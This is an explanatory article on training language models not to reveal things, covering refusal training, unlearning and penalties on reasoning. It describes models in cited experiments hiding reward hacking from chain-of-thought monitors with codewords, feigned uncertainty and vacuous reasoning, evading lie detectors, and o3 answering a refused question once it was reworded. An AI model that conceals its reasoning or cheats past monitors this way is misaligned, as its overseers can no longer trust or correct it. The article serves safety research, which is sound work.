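# Training Models Not to Reveal Something: Concealment Versus Removal

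## What it means to withhold something rather than lack it

Developers routinely train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, not to say certain things. A model may learn to refuse requests for weapons instructions, to stop reproducing a copyrighted book, to avoid mentioning cheating in its written reasoning, or to keep a fact confidential. Such training can remove the knowledge or behaviour it targets. It can also leave that knowledge or behaviour in place and only stop the model from disclosing it. Disclosure here means stating, in an answer or in reasoning, something the model knows, intends or is doing.

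A model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can produce the same wrong output, as Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, so it can be impossible to tell them apart from their answers alone. Concealment may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot not to recite private data. But a developer who wants to certify that a model cannot help build a weapon needs the knowledge to be removed, because someone may find a way to extract it.

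### How training changes what a model says

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a small, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the update shifts the weights to make the example's next token more probable at each position. Training on an example in which the assistant replies "I can't help with that" therefore makes those words more probable after similar questions. No step in the procedure finds where the network stores the withheld answer and deletes it.

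Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The reward may come from a second network trained on human preferences, or from a mechanical check that returns 1 if a maths answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x,y) is the reward, training moves the weights along the average of r(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this is the same gradient as in training on examples, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward. Two responses with the same reward therefore count equally, whatever went on inside the network to produce them.

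Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Lambert gives the example of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, which was asked for a short poem about a goldfish and wrote notes on bowls, fins and rhyme schemes before writing the poem. On hard problems, such notes help the model reach its answer. The standard network design has a fixed number of layers, and the results of late layers can get back to early ones only as text that the network reads in again, so a long enough series of steps has to be written down. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory. Reasoning text is load-bearing when the model uses its particular words to reach its answer. Under output supervision, developers reward or penalise only the final answer, so the reasoning may contain things that training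 penalises in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Not all developers keep strictly to this. Lambert lists several that reward reasoning for staying in one language or penalise excessive length.

Developers use monitors to read the chain of thought because it can be revealing. A monitor is a program or second model that reads a model's text or actions and flags bad behaviour; the simplest kind searches for forbidden strings. A probe instead reads the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. It is a small classifier trained to tell what those numbers represent. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second language model can be a precise monitor but adds cost and delay, while a probe reuses computation the model has already done and can score every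 token as it appears. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes were first used to diagnose what information a network holds and where, and only later as safety monitors. The diagnostic use matters most for withheld knowledge, since a probe may pick up a fact that the model never writes down.

### Four settings

Training against disclosure, and research on it, happens mostly in four settings. Each has a different mismatch between what the developer wants to remove and what the training signal measures.

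Refusal training aims to stop a model from giving harmful help. The training signal measures the model's response to a given prompt, traditionally by whether it refused when it should have. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer scheme at OpenAI in which one grader scores safety, s, and another scores helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A plainly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. Both graders use only the prompt and the final response, so neither tests whether the model still has the dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's o3, a model trained on refusals, plainly still had it in one case. It declined a question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound at a distance, but answered in full when the same request was worded as a neutral engineering problem.

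Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as personal data or hazardous biology, from a trained model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defends a strict standard for it: the resulting model must be indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Retraining a large model for the comparison is usually too expensive, so most evaluations instead check whether the model fails to give the reference answers to questions about the forgotten part. A model that refused every such question would do well on that measure. Some unlearning methods lower the probability of unwanted answers, some scramble the activations that a topic produces, and some teach a replacement answer or an "I don't know". *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, classes one family of methods as intended for suppression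 and presents them as the pragmatic choice because complete removal is so hard to guarantee.

A developer may penalize a model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, when it contains something the developer dislikes, commonly a plan for reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high training score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. The developer wants the plan gone, but the penalty depends on the words in the reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as r = r_task − p_CoT, where r_task is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and p_CoT is a deduction for each forbidden string in the reasoning.

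With secrecy, the developer wants the model to keep the knowledge but not disclose it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of first-person questions, on topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one gender. They added examples that trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. The resulting model used the user's gender in its answers but denied knowing it. Other researchers lock knowledge behind a password. *Seamless Deception* (2026) repurposes unlearning algorithms to do this, so that the model learns not to answer "Who is Einstein?" unless a key comes before the question. A developer can also just put an instruction to keep quiet in the prompt, which involves no training signal. These cases are artificial, but the researcher knows for certain that the model has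 the knowledge, which is rarely true in the other settings.

### Five outcomes and how to tell them apart

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on its internal files, including papers on Project Heron, an unannounced plan to leave its Leeds warehouse next spring. The company then trains the assistant until the word "Heron" no longer appears in its answers or reasoning. One way to test whether the assistant still has the knowledge is to ask a question that depends on the plan without naming it, such as how long a lease the company should sign in Leeds. A model that draws on the Heron papers will recommend a few months, while one that never saw them will recommend, say, five years, because long leases are cheaper.

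**Absence** means that the knowledge or behaviour is no longer in the model, so no test can recover it without supplying the answer itself. If the knowledge is absent, the assistant recommends five years, as would a copy never trained on the Heron papers. Rewording the question does not recover any knowledge of the project, and neither does a relearning test, in which researchers briefly retrain the model on a few of the papers to see whether the contents of the others return. Researchers need the untrained copy for comparison because a model can learn or infer the same fact from other sources. If a local newspaper had printed rumours of the move, a model that never saw the papers might still guess it, and by Yoon and colleagues' standard a properly unlearned model should then guess it too. No set of tests can prove absence outright, because a test can only fail to find the knowledge.

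**Suppression** means that the model keeps the knowledge or behaviour but does not state it under ordinary questioning. For example, the assistant says "I can't discuss that" when someone asks about Heron but still recommends the short lease. In other cases, the plan comes out through elicitation, which is any method of getting a model to state what it knows but does not volunteer, and one clear recovery is enough to show that the knowledge is not absent.

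Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between withholding knowledge and lacking it. Dingeto counts a capability as withheld if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights. By this test, unlearned models count as erased, even though Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what they lost. By the stricter standard of absence, a model that regains the unseen Heron papers in a relearning test had only suppressed them. Dingeto does find a difference inside the models. A probe could still read the right answer in models that were concealing it, but after unlearning its accuracy fell to the level for questions whose answers the models had never known. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to argue that existing unlearning methods suppress knowledge at the output stage while the network beneath retains it. *LLM Unlearning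 for Cyber Defense* (2026) allows for an intermediate level, where knowledge is weakened but not eliminated, which seems the most workable view. Knowledge may return after a reworded question or only after retraining, so a claim that a model has forgotten something means little unless it specifies which of these the model withstood.

Content in a chain of thought can also be obfuscated, the general term for cases where it still shapes what the model does but its text has changed so that a given check no longer detects it. **Substitution** is obfuscation in which a euphemism, synonym or codeword carries the forbidden content. For example, the assistant writes "given the bird, keep it short" and recommends a few months. Substitution can be recognized because the answer depends on the stand-in. If "the bird" is replaced with the codeword for a project that doesn't affect the warehouse, the recommendation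 changes. Skaf and colleagues found that a model switched to single letters after it lost reward for writing "Heads" and "Tails".

**Internalised reasoning** is a reasoning step that the network still performs but no longer writes out. The assistant's written reasoning now covers rents and notice periods, and nothing in it stands for Heron, yet it still concludes with a lease of a few months. Only the length of the lease distinguishes this text from a case of absence. Unlike in substitution, rewriting the reasoning does not change the answer.

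Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned this kind of rewriting into a measurement. They take the probability p₀ of the model's answer after its own reasoning, alter the reasoning, and take the new probability p₁. The score is (log p₀ − log p₁) / −(log p₀ + log p₁), with the sign reversed for paraphrases. It stays near zero if the alteration did nothing and approaches one in size if the answer collapsed. They use three alterations:

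- Deleting the reasoning shows whether the model needed it at all.
- Paraphrasing it shows whether the answer hung on exact wording, as it would with an arbitrary code.
- Swapping in the same length of reasoning about an unrelated problem shows whether the content mattered, or only the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens.

If the answer stays the same when the model's written reasoning is replaced with irrelevant text, but changes when that reasoning is deleted, this suggests internalised reasoning. If the answer also stays the same after deletion, the model did not need to write anything, and the text may be a justification for an answer it had already settled on. Paraphrasing is an unreliable test in the Heron case, because a paraphraser could change "the bird" to "the wading bird" and the code would still work. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Decision-Theoretic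 Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that some hidden codes resist paraphrasing.

**Distortion** is a false, vague or misleading statement given in place of the withheld one. When a manager asks why the lease should be short, the assistant replies that Leeds rents are about to fall. An investigator who calls this distortion rather than error has to show that the model has the real reason, for example by changing the rent forecast and finding that the recommendation stays the same. The same check applies to unlearning methods that teach a replacement answer. The replacement is a distortion if elicitation still recovers the original answer, and an error if training has overwritten it. A denial such as "I know of no such project" is also a distortion because it is false, unlike a refusal such as "I can't discuss that." Cywiński and colleagues' models therefore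 show both suppression and distortion, as do the censored Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Hidden from whom, and whether on purpose

A search for the string "Heron" misses "the bird", while an employee reading the same sentence would understand it immediately. Obfuscation is a relation between a text and an observer, and Skaf and colleagues accordingly define it always with reference to a particular monitor. Anwar and colleagues put a number on the relation. They give one piece of reasoning to a receiver, a model that can use whatever code the text contains, and to a sentinel, a model of similar ability that does not know the code. Then they compare how much the text helps each with some task:

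Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Here I is the gain from seeing the text, for instance in accuracy. A positive Δ means that the text contains something the receiver can use and the sentinel cannot. The gap shrank when the sentinel had more room to reason about the text, and it also depended on the task. Anwar and colleagues enciphered some reasoning by moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, which leaves digits unchanged. The sentinel could still use the text to get the answers to maths problems, but it became much worse at telling whether the text contained remarks about being under evaluation. A claim that a model's reasoning is readable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a reader and a question. For safety purposes, the reader is the monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that a monitor may be unable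 to follow the reasoning even when the text is human-readable. Internalised reasoning is hidden from anyone who reads only the text, though a probe might still detect it.

Neither suppression nor obfuscation requires a motive, although words like "withhold" and "hide" suggest one. Training raises the probability of responses that scored well, whether or not the model wants anything. Skaf and colleagues did not prompt the model to conceal anything; the reward alone produced the codewords. The o3 case requires even less, because refusal training had tied refusal to signs of bad intent in the prompt, so a request without those signs got an answer. Strange wording can also appear without any penalty, as a harmless by-product of training, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether one odd passage of o3's reasoning is an attempt at encoding.

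Deliberate concealment is still possible. Korbak and colleagues expect that future models may be able to obfuscate their reasoning on purpose, particularly if they can tell that someone is monitoring it. An investigator cannot determine from the lease question whether the assistant intends to conceal Heron, but can establish that the Heron papers still drive its recommendation.

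## Why a penalty on disclosure can reward hiding

A coding model can pass its tests by writing a working program or by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. If the developer deducts reward whenever a monitor flags a plan to cheat in the chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by cheating without writing the plan down.

The argument that such a penalty can favour hiding rests on four premises:

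1. Cheating earns a higher task score than honest work.
2. The penalty depends on what the monitor flags, and not on whether the model cheated.
3. There is some way to cheat that the monitor flags less often.
4. Training moves the model towards whichever way of responding earns the most reward in total.

A model that cheats and evades the monitor keeps the high task score and avoids most of the penalty. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a 2022 passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". The balance between the two can vary from case to case.

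### A worked example

Let T be the average task score for some way of responding, q the share of its responses that the monitor flags, and λ the weight of the penalty. The average reward is then

R = T − λq

This is Skaf and colleagues' reward, with the penalty written as a weight times a flagging rate. The scores and rates in the table are invented. Hidden cheating scores slightly lower on the task than open cheating because the model cannot write out its plan.

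| Way of responding | T | q | R at λ = 0.1 | R at λ = 1 | R at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 90% | **0.86** | 0.05 | −8.05 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.85 | 5% | 0.845 | **0.80** | 0.35 |
| Honest work | 0.55 | 1% | 0.549 | 0.54 | **0.45** |

Open cheating is the best choice under a light penalty, hidden cheating under a moderate one, and honest work only under a heavy one. Hidden cheating overtakes open cheating when 0.85 − 0.05λ exceeds 0.95 − 0.90λ, which happens above λ = 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12. Honest work overtakes hidden cheating when 0.55 − 0.01λ exceeds 0.85 − 0.05λ, which happens above λ = 0.30/0.04 = 7.5.

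If the model had no way to hide, honest work would score higher than open cheating once the penalty weight passed 0.40/0.89, or about 0.45. The option of hiding therefore raises the necessary penalty about seventeenfold. At weights between 0.45 and 7.5, a model that has not yet learned to hide may become honest for a while, then cheat again once it learns. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a small Qwen model trained on short Python problems with a reward for avoiding a monitor's flags. Cheating declined for about 400 training steps, then returned, with reasoning that fooled the monitor.

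In general, honest work beats hidden cheating only if

λ > (T_hidden − T_honest) / (q_hidden − q_honest)

The numerator is what the model gains by cheating, and the denominator is how much more often the monitor flags hidden cheating than honest work. If the monitor flagged hidden cheating 2% of the time instead of 5%, the necessary weight would rise from 7.5 to 30. If it flagged both equally often, hidden cheating would stay 0.30 ahead of honest work at every weight. If it flagged honest work more often, perhaps because honest models discuss the tests openly, a heavier penalty would increase that lead.

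A model can also avoid a very heavy penalty by giving a blank reply. The reply earns nothing, but the monitor never flags it, so its reward is zero. The average reward for honest work falls below zero once λ passes 55, because of the 1% of false alarms. If the monitor caught 1.5% of hidden cheating, honest work would score higher than hidden cheating only with λ above 60, and a blank reply would then score higher than either. Skaf and colleagues met a version of this problem in practice, and penalized very short responses to keep their model from dropping its reasoning altogether.

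It is also easy to use the wrong value for q_hidden. A developer will usually know how often a monitor catches cheating in existing examples, but the calculation needs its success rate on whatever the model writes after training. The two rates can be very different. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave a lie a value of 2 if a detector missed it and −1 if the detector caught it, while the truth was worth 1. A lie that the detector catches with probability t is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, so lying is worth more than telling the truth only if t is below one third. One of their detectors caught 57% of the lies in the original data. At that rate, a lie would have been worth 0.29 on average. A model trained with that detector nevertheless lied in 93% of its responses, nearly all of which scored below the detector's threshold.

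### Penalising a model or discarding it

A developer can use the same monitor without putting it in the reward, by testing finished models and discarding those that fail. MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this is much safer. In his example, 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model, one with aims its developer does not want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change in the weights is enough to make any misaligned model pass. If failing the test lowers the reward during training, training will probably make that small change to misaligned models, and a model that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer only applies the test at the end, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 pass, so a model that passes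 has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The 50% figure assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. Commenters on the post replied that training methods probably succeed or fail together, so a developer whose first ten models fail should not expect much from the eleventh. Developers also choose their next method based on the last failure, which makes repeated testing a slow search for models that pass. MacDermott accepts that this can happen but thinks it does much less damage than training directly on the test. He also accepts that a weak test achieves little when alignment is rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

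Even discarding the models that fail a test raises the proportion of undetected misaligned models among those that remain. Of MacDermott's original 100 models, 9 are misaligned in a way that the test misses, but they make up half of those that pass. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* builds a model of training around this effect. A share A of possible models are aligned, a share W scheme detectably (they deceive their developers, but a monitor can catch them), and a share S scheme undetectably. Removing the detectable schemers raises the chance of getting an undetectable one from S to S/(A + S). With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance rises from 10% to about 14%.

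Training against the monitor may do better than removal alone if it teaches the model something general about honesty. Let G be the factor by which training raises the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. The chance of an undetectable schemer is then S/(S + G·A), which is lower than before only if G exceeds 1 + W/A, or 1.5 in this example. The more of its separately trained models a developer catches scheming, the larger W is, and the larger G must be for training to be worth the risk. The post concludes that developers should usually abstain, because they have little evidence that G is large enough. That seems right where they could use the monitor's warnings in other ways, such as refusing to deploy the model. It is less clear for minor faults that turn up constantly, and one commenter argues that continuing to see the same failures is of little use.

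### Why training on outputs cannot establish absence

Fine-tuning on example answers raises a related problem, even without a monitor. The standard loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y|x)

where θ stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y. The weights affect this number only through the probabilities of those responses. Suppose the company in the Heron example trains its assistant to answer a thousand questions about the project with "I don't know of such a project". One set of weights might produce that reply because it contains nothing about the move from Leeds. Another might contain the whole plan and produce the reply whenever the word "Heron" appears. If both give the reply the same probability on all thousand questions, they have the same loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the plan is absent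 rather than suppressed.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a similar difficulty with a model that predicts sensor readings. The readings may look good because all is well or because someone has tampered with the sensors, and the readings alone do not show which.

Training may even favour suppression over removal. The assistant starts with the plan in its weights, and the loss raises the score of each token in the reply in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. Once the assistant gives the reply 99% of the time, almost no pressure remains to change anything deeper in the network. If a small adjustment near the output is enough to produce the reply, training can therefore leave the plan in place.

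The company could add more questions, including the one about the lease. This would rule out some ways of keeping the plan, but there would always be questions it had not thought of. Even identical answers to every possible question would not show whether the plan had been removed, because two networks can behave identically and still respond differently to retraining.

A toy network with three weights shows how suppressing facts differs from removing them. It answers one question with a × b₁ and another with a × b₂. The weights b₁ and b₂ store two facts, the numbers 5 and 3, and a is a gate, initially 1, that lets them through. Setting a to 0 suppresses both facts, while setting b₁ and b₂ to 0 removes them. Either way, the network answers 0 to both questions. Now suppose a researcher retrains each version in small steps on the first question only, until it answers 5. In the suppressed version,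 a rises to about 0.98, and the answer to the second question returns to about 2.9 even though the researcher never trained the network on that question. In the version with the facts removed, the second answer stays at 0. Researchers use a relearning test to look for the same difference in a language model.

Fine-tuning may still overwrite the knowledge, particularly if the training is long or the network reuses the same weights for something else. Some unlearning methods also add a loss term that scrambles internal activations, so the loss depends on more than the output. But that term measures activations only on a chosen set of prompts, so it too can be low while the knowledge remains somewhere it does not measure. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a method has removed the knowledge. Checking this requires recovery tests.

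### When the argument fails

A case against penalties that allowed no exceptions would rule out nearly all safety training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who points out that every training signal is a stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no basic reason why developers may train on a model's answers but not on its internals. Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to keep a check that training has not touched. A developer who penalises bad answers can still read the reasoning for signs of trouble, but one who penalises the reasoning has to look inside the network, where the tools are weaker. Both views are compatible with the arithmetic, which gives different results for different models and monitors.

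Hiding may lower a model's task score too much to be worthwhile. In the worked example, hidden cheating is never the best choice if its task score falls below about 0.57, because as the penalty weight rises, honest work overtakes open cheating before hidden cheating does. But this threshold is barely above the honest score of 0.55, so hiding could lose most of the gain from cheating and still be the best choice at some penalty weights. The drop in score may also be temporary. When Skaf and colleagues penalised a model for using characters' names while it reasoned about stories, its scores dropped at first and then recovered as it learned substitutes. Developers can make hiding harder by combining checks that fail in different ways, since the model then has to evade all of them with the same response.

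Training may also fail to produce the hidden policy. Reinforcement learning strengthens only responses that the model writes, so the model won't learn a high-reward trick it never tries. In Skaf and colleagues' coin-flip task, only one of three runs produced a working code, even though the researchers had adjusted the training to encourage variety. Runs succeeded faster when the researchers suggested a code in the prompt or added ready-made coded solutions to the training data. Cundy and Gleave found a similar effect when they compared two training methods. GRPO had the model write its own responses and rewarded the better ones, which gave it many chances to discover what the detector missed. With weak detectors, this produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. DPO used a fixed set of paired responses, and its models lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy.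 However, developers can't easily rely on this protection, because they have other reasons to want models that explore well.

The honest policy may be closer to where training starts. Developers often subtract another term, βD, where D (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. At λ = 1 in the worked example, hidden cheating scores 0.26 higher than honest work. If the reference model is honest, so that D is about 0 for honest work and 2 for hidden cheating, any β above 0.13 makes honest work score higher. Cundy and Gleave observed this effect with a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed, but lying fell towards zero as β increased. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026)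 likewise describes earlier work in which honesty appeared once both the KL term and the detector penalty were large enough. However, developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β, which weakens the effect, and if the reference model already cheats, the KL term penalizes moving away from cheating.

Honest work also has to be within the model's ability. Suppose the tasks are so hard that honest attempts score only 0.05. Honest work then beats hidden cheating only if the penalty weight is above 20, but a blank reply beats honest work at any weight above 5, so no weight makes honest work the best choice. The developer would do better to fix the tests or choose easier tasks.

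Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. If the cheating itself takes that much thought, the model cannot simply leave the plan out. It has to give up the cheating, pay the penalty, or put the plan in words that the monitor does not recognise. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning was easier to monitor on tasks that required it, but they show mathematically that this is no guarantee. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the fact of whether the output cheats. Then

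I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells an observer about another. If the model needs its reasoning to produce the output, the left side is above zero. All of that information could still lie in the last term, which covers everything about the output except whether it cheats. A model might work out the structure of a program in writing, for example, and give no sign that the program will recognise the test cases. Even an ideal monitor would then learn nothing about cheating from the reasoning.

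Earlier work that Zhou and Tao review suggests that a penalty does damage when it targets text the model needs to earn the task reward. A penalty for swearing or switching languages rarely conflicts with the task like this, but a penalty for planning to cheat does whenever cheating earns reward and the model has to plan it in writing.

A model's reasoning can become less informative even when it is left out of the reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also trained models with no monitor penalty, on hard maths problems and on translating theorems into the proof language Lean, and monitor accuracy still dropped sharply. The models wrote what looked like genuine working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited a flaw in the scoring. A penalty is therefore not the only cause of hidden cheating, but adding one made monitor accuracy fall further on both tasks.

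A developer who uses a penalty cannot tell from it alone whether the model has become honest, because the penalty is low for both honest work and hidden cheating. Zhou and Tao penalised a model for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, which was a sign of hard-coding in their tasks. Two of their runs differed only in the random seed, and both ended with a median score of zero on this measure, but 16% of responses cheated in one run and 94% in the other. The difference showed up only in tests the model had never seen.

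## Experiments that penalise what a model's reasoning says

To test how a penalty affects forbidden content, researchers need a task in which the content is easy to recognise and the answer depends on it. Skaf and colleagues used multiplication, coin flips and short stories. In each, they banned words that were harmless but useful, so the model had no honest alternative to switch to.

Their monitor was a string matcher. It is much weaker than the language models developers use as monitors, but nobody can dispute whether a text got past it.

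### Substitutes for banned words

In the multiplication task, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to work out products such as 234 × 789, which it could only do by breaking the problem into written steps. Skaf and colleagues ran three rounds with longer and longer lists:

- When they banned only the asterisk, the model wrote "times".
- When they banned seven strings, including "x", "times", "by" and "prod", it wrote "\cdot", the typesetting command for a raised dot.
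- When they banned about 70 synonyms and symbols that a language model had suggested, it used a Unicode character that looks almost the same as an asterisk but has a different code.

Each round of training took less than two hours. The penalty was 1 − e^(−0.2n), where n is a weighted count of the banned strings in the reasoning. The first banned string added 0.18 to the penalty and the eleventh only about 0.02, so the model gained most from removing the last few that remained. Skaf and colleagues applied the penalty only after the model had learned the task, because a model that could already solve the problems seemed to find substitutes more easily.

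Anyone reading the reasoning would still recognise it as multiplication. The coin-flip task offered fewer synonyms. The model reads which side a coin starts on, then a series of statements about whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before, and must name the final side. Skaf and colleagues banned "Heads" and "Tails", then "Head" and "Tail", and finally "H" and "T". In a successful run, the model wrote "R" and "L" instead. Other runs produced "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". Skaf and colleagues see no link in meaning between the letters and the words they replaced, though "D" and "P" might come from "different" and "previous", which both appear in the puzzle.

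Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model relied on the letters in its written reasoning or solved the puzzles internally without them. On 320 puzzles, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model normally got 98% right, and it still did when they inserted only the label "Flip 1:", so the interruption itself did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell to 56% when they inserted the label followed by "R", and to 55% with "L".

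If the forced letter was correct for about half the puzzles, a model that always reasoned from it would get about half the answers right. Judging by the observed figures, the model recovered from a wrong letter in roughly one case in eight. It was therefore using the letters to work out its answers, which makes this a case of substitution rather than internalised reasoning.

Models may not learn such codes readily, since a code emerged in only one of the three main coin-flip runs. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, an even smaller model earned reward both for correct maths answers and for reasoning that a classifier judged illegible, and a system prompt asked it to write illegibly. It learned to fool a simple classifier, but with a stronger one it never learned to write reasoning that was both illegible and effective.

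Larger models may have less need of a code. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that base models that predict text more accurately also reason better without written steps. It also finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. A model that can track a coin through ten flips without written steps could leave the sides out of its chain of thought instead of encoding them. Experiments on models with 3 billion weights therefore show that codewords are possible, but are a poor guide to which kind of hiding a much larger model would learn.

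### Names that nobody had penalised

Skaf and colleagues used the story task to test whether a model learns to disguise penalised words in general or only memorises a replacement for each one. They gave a model with 7 billion weights short narratives and asked what one character knew or believed about another. They penalised it for using the characters' names in its reasoning. The test stories included names absent from training, so the model could not have learned specific replacements for them.

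In both sets of stories, the model used fewer real names, and stand-ins became more common almost as soon as the penalty began. Skaf and colleagues read the test reasoning by hand every 96 training steps and sorted the stand-ins into types. The model used nicknames, initials, Chinese characters, odd punctuation and names in all capitals. It sometimes called characters "Raz" for no identifiable reason.

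This is good evidence that the model's avoidance of names extended to new ones, but weaker evidence that it had a general code for them. In one published example, about a story on mixology, the model reasons at length about whether "Mixology" might be a person before it answers yes. In another, it treats a name in the question as a typing error and substitutes a different character. Confusion could explain these examples as easily as encoding. Skaf and colleagues ran the forced-letter test only on coin flips, so for the stories, the main sign that the stand-ins carried information is that scores recovered as the stand-ins spread.

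Training also led the model to avoid the penalty in several ways that did not involve a code. The model often continued its reasoning outside the marked section where the penalty applied, so Skaf and colleagues had to change how they separated reasoning from answers. With a simpler reward, it wrote random words that were not names and did not attempt the question. In early runs, the prompt asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began to write names in lower case too, which got them past a matcher that looked for capitals. Skaf and colleagues removed the instruction because they wanted to study only the effects of the reward. Developers' prompts often include such formatting requests, so the early runs may be closer to ordinary practice than the experiment without the instruction.

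### Cheating on unseen tasks

Unlike the experiments with coin sides and characters' names, an earlier OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues (2025) targeted misconduct. Skaf and colleagues report that, in that study, penalising mentions of a reward hack removed them from the model's reasoning, but the hacking continued. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) as evidence that this hiding can carry over to tasks that were not in the model's training.

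Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information. The system prompt instructed the model to ignore the leak, but the reward went to answers that used it. They had four sets of questions:

- exam questions with leaked grader scores that pointed to a wrong answer;
- factual questions in which the user had already stated a belief, and agreeing earned the reward;
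- a choice between two pieces of code, where the faulty one passed a narrow set of leaked tests;
- moral choices in which the corrupt option benefited the user.

Each model was trained on three of the sets, mixed with 800 ordinary exam questions, and then tested on the fourth. It also faced a medical test in which a user stated a false and dangerous belief about treatment. During training, a second language model deducted reward for any sign that the model was exploiting the leak. This second model read the chain of thought in some runs, and in others only a summary that the trained model wrote for the user afterwards.

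When the chain of thought was penalised, the models exploited the leaks nearly every time on their training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of the reasoning. In the runs that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues plotted, the models also exploited leaks in the held-out set and agreed with false beliefs in the medical test, and the monitor still flagged very little. The new finding is that the models' silence about reward hacking spreads from task to task, as earlier research had established for the hacking itself.

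The models' reasoning took three forms. In some cases the model feigned uncertainty, appearing to misunderstand the question and then guess the rewarded answer at random. On a question about burns, for example, it expressed doubt about basic first aid and then chose the user's preferred remedy, essential oils, over the correct treatment. Other reasoning was vacuous, with comments on the prompt's grammar and little about its content. The rest looked like normal work on the problem but kept ending at the rewarded answer without mentioning the leak.

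A real guess would land on the rewarded option about as often as on any other. A model that chooses it nearly every time is using the leak, so its stated uncertainty is a distortion in the sense defined earlier. The vacuous and normal-looking texts are harder to classify. The models did not need to write anything to copy a leaked answer, so these texts could accompany a decision the network had already made. This also limits what the experiment can show about dangerous behaviour that a model has to plan in writing.

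The strength of the transfer is also uncertain. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained with four random seeds and plotted the clearest examples, which shows that the effect can happen but gives little idea of how often. They also checked whether the models had only learned to keep quiet about anything inside the tags that marked the leaks in training. When they wrote the leaked information into the question as ordinary prose, the larger model still hid its use of leaked scores and leaked code tests. The hiding did not carry over to the factual questions with a stated belief, and the results for the moral choices were mixed. So the models seem to have learned something about the content of the leaks, but part of what they learned depended on the format.

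### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

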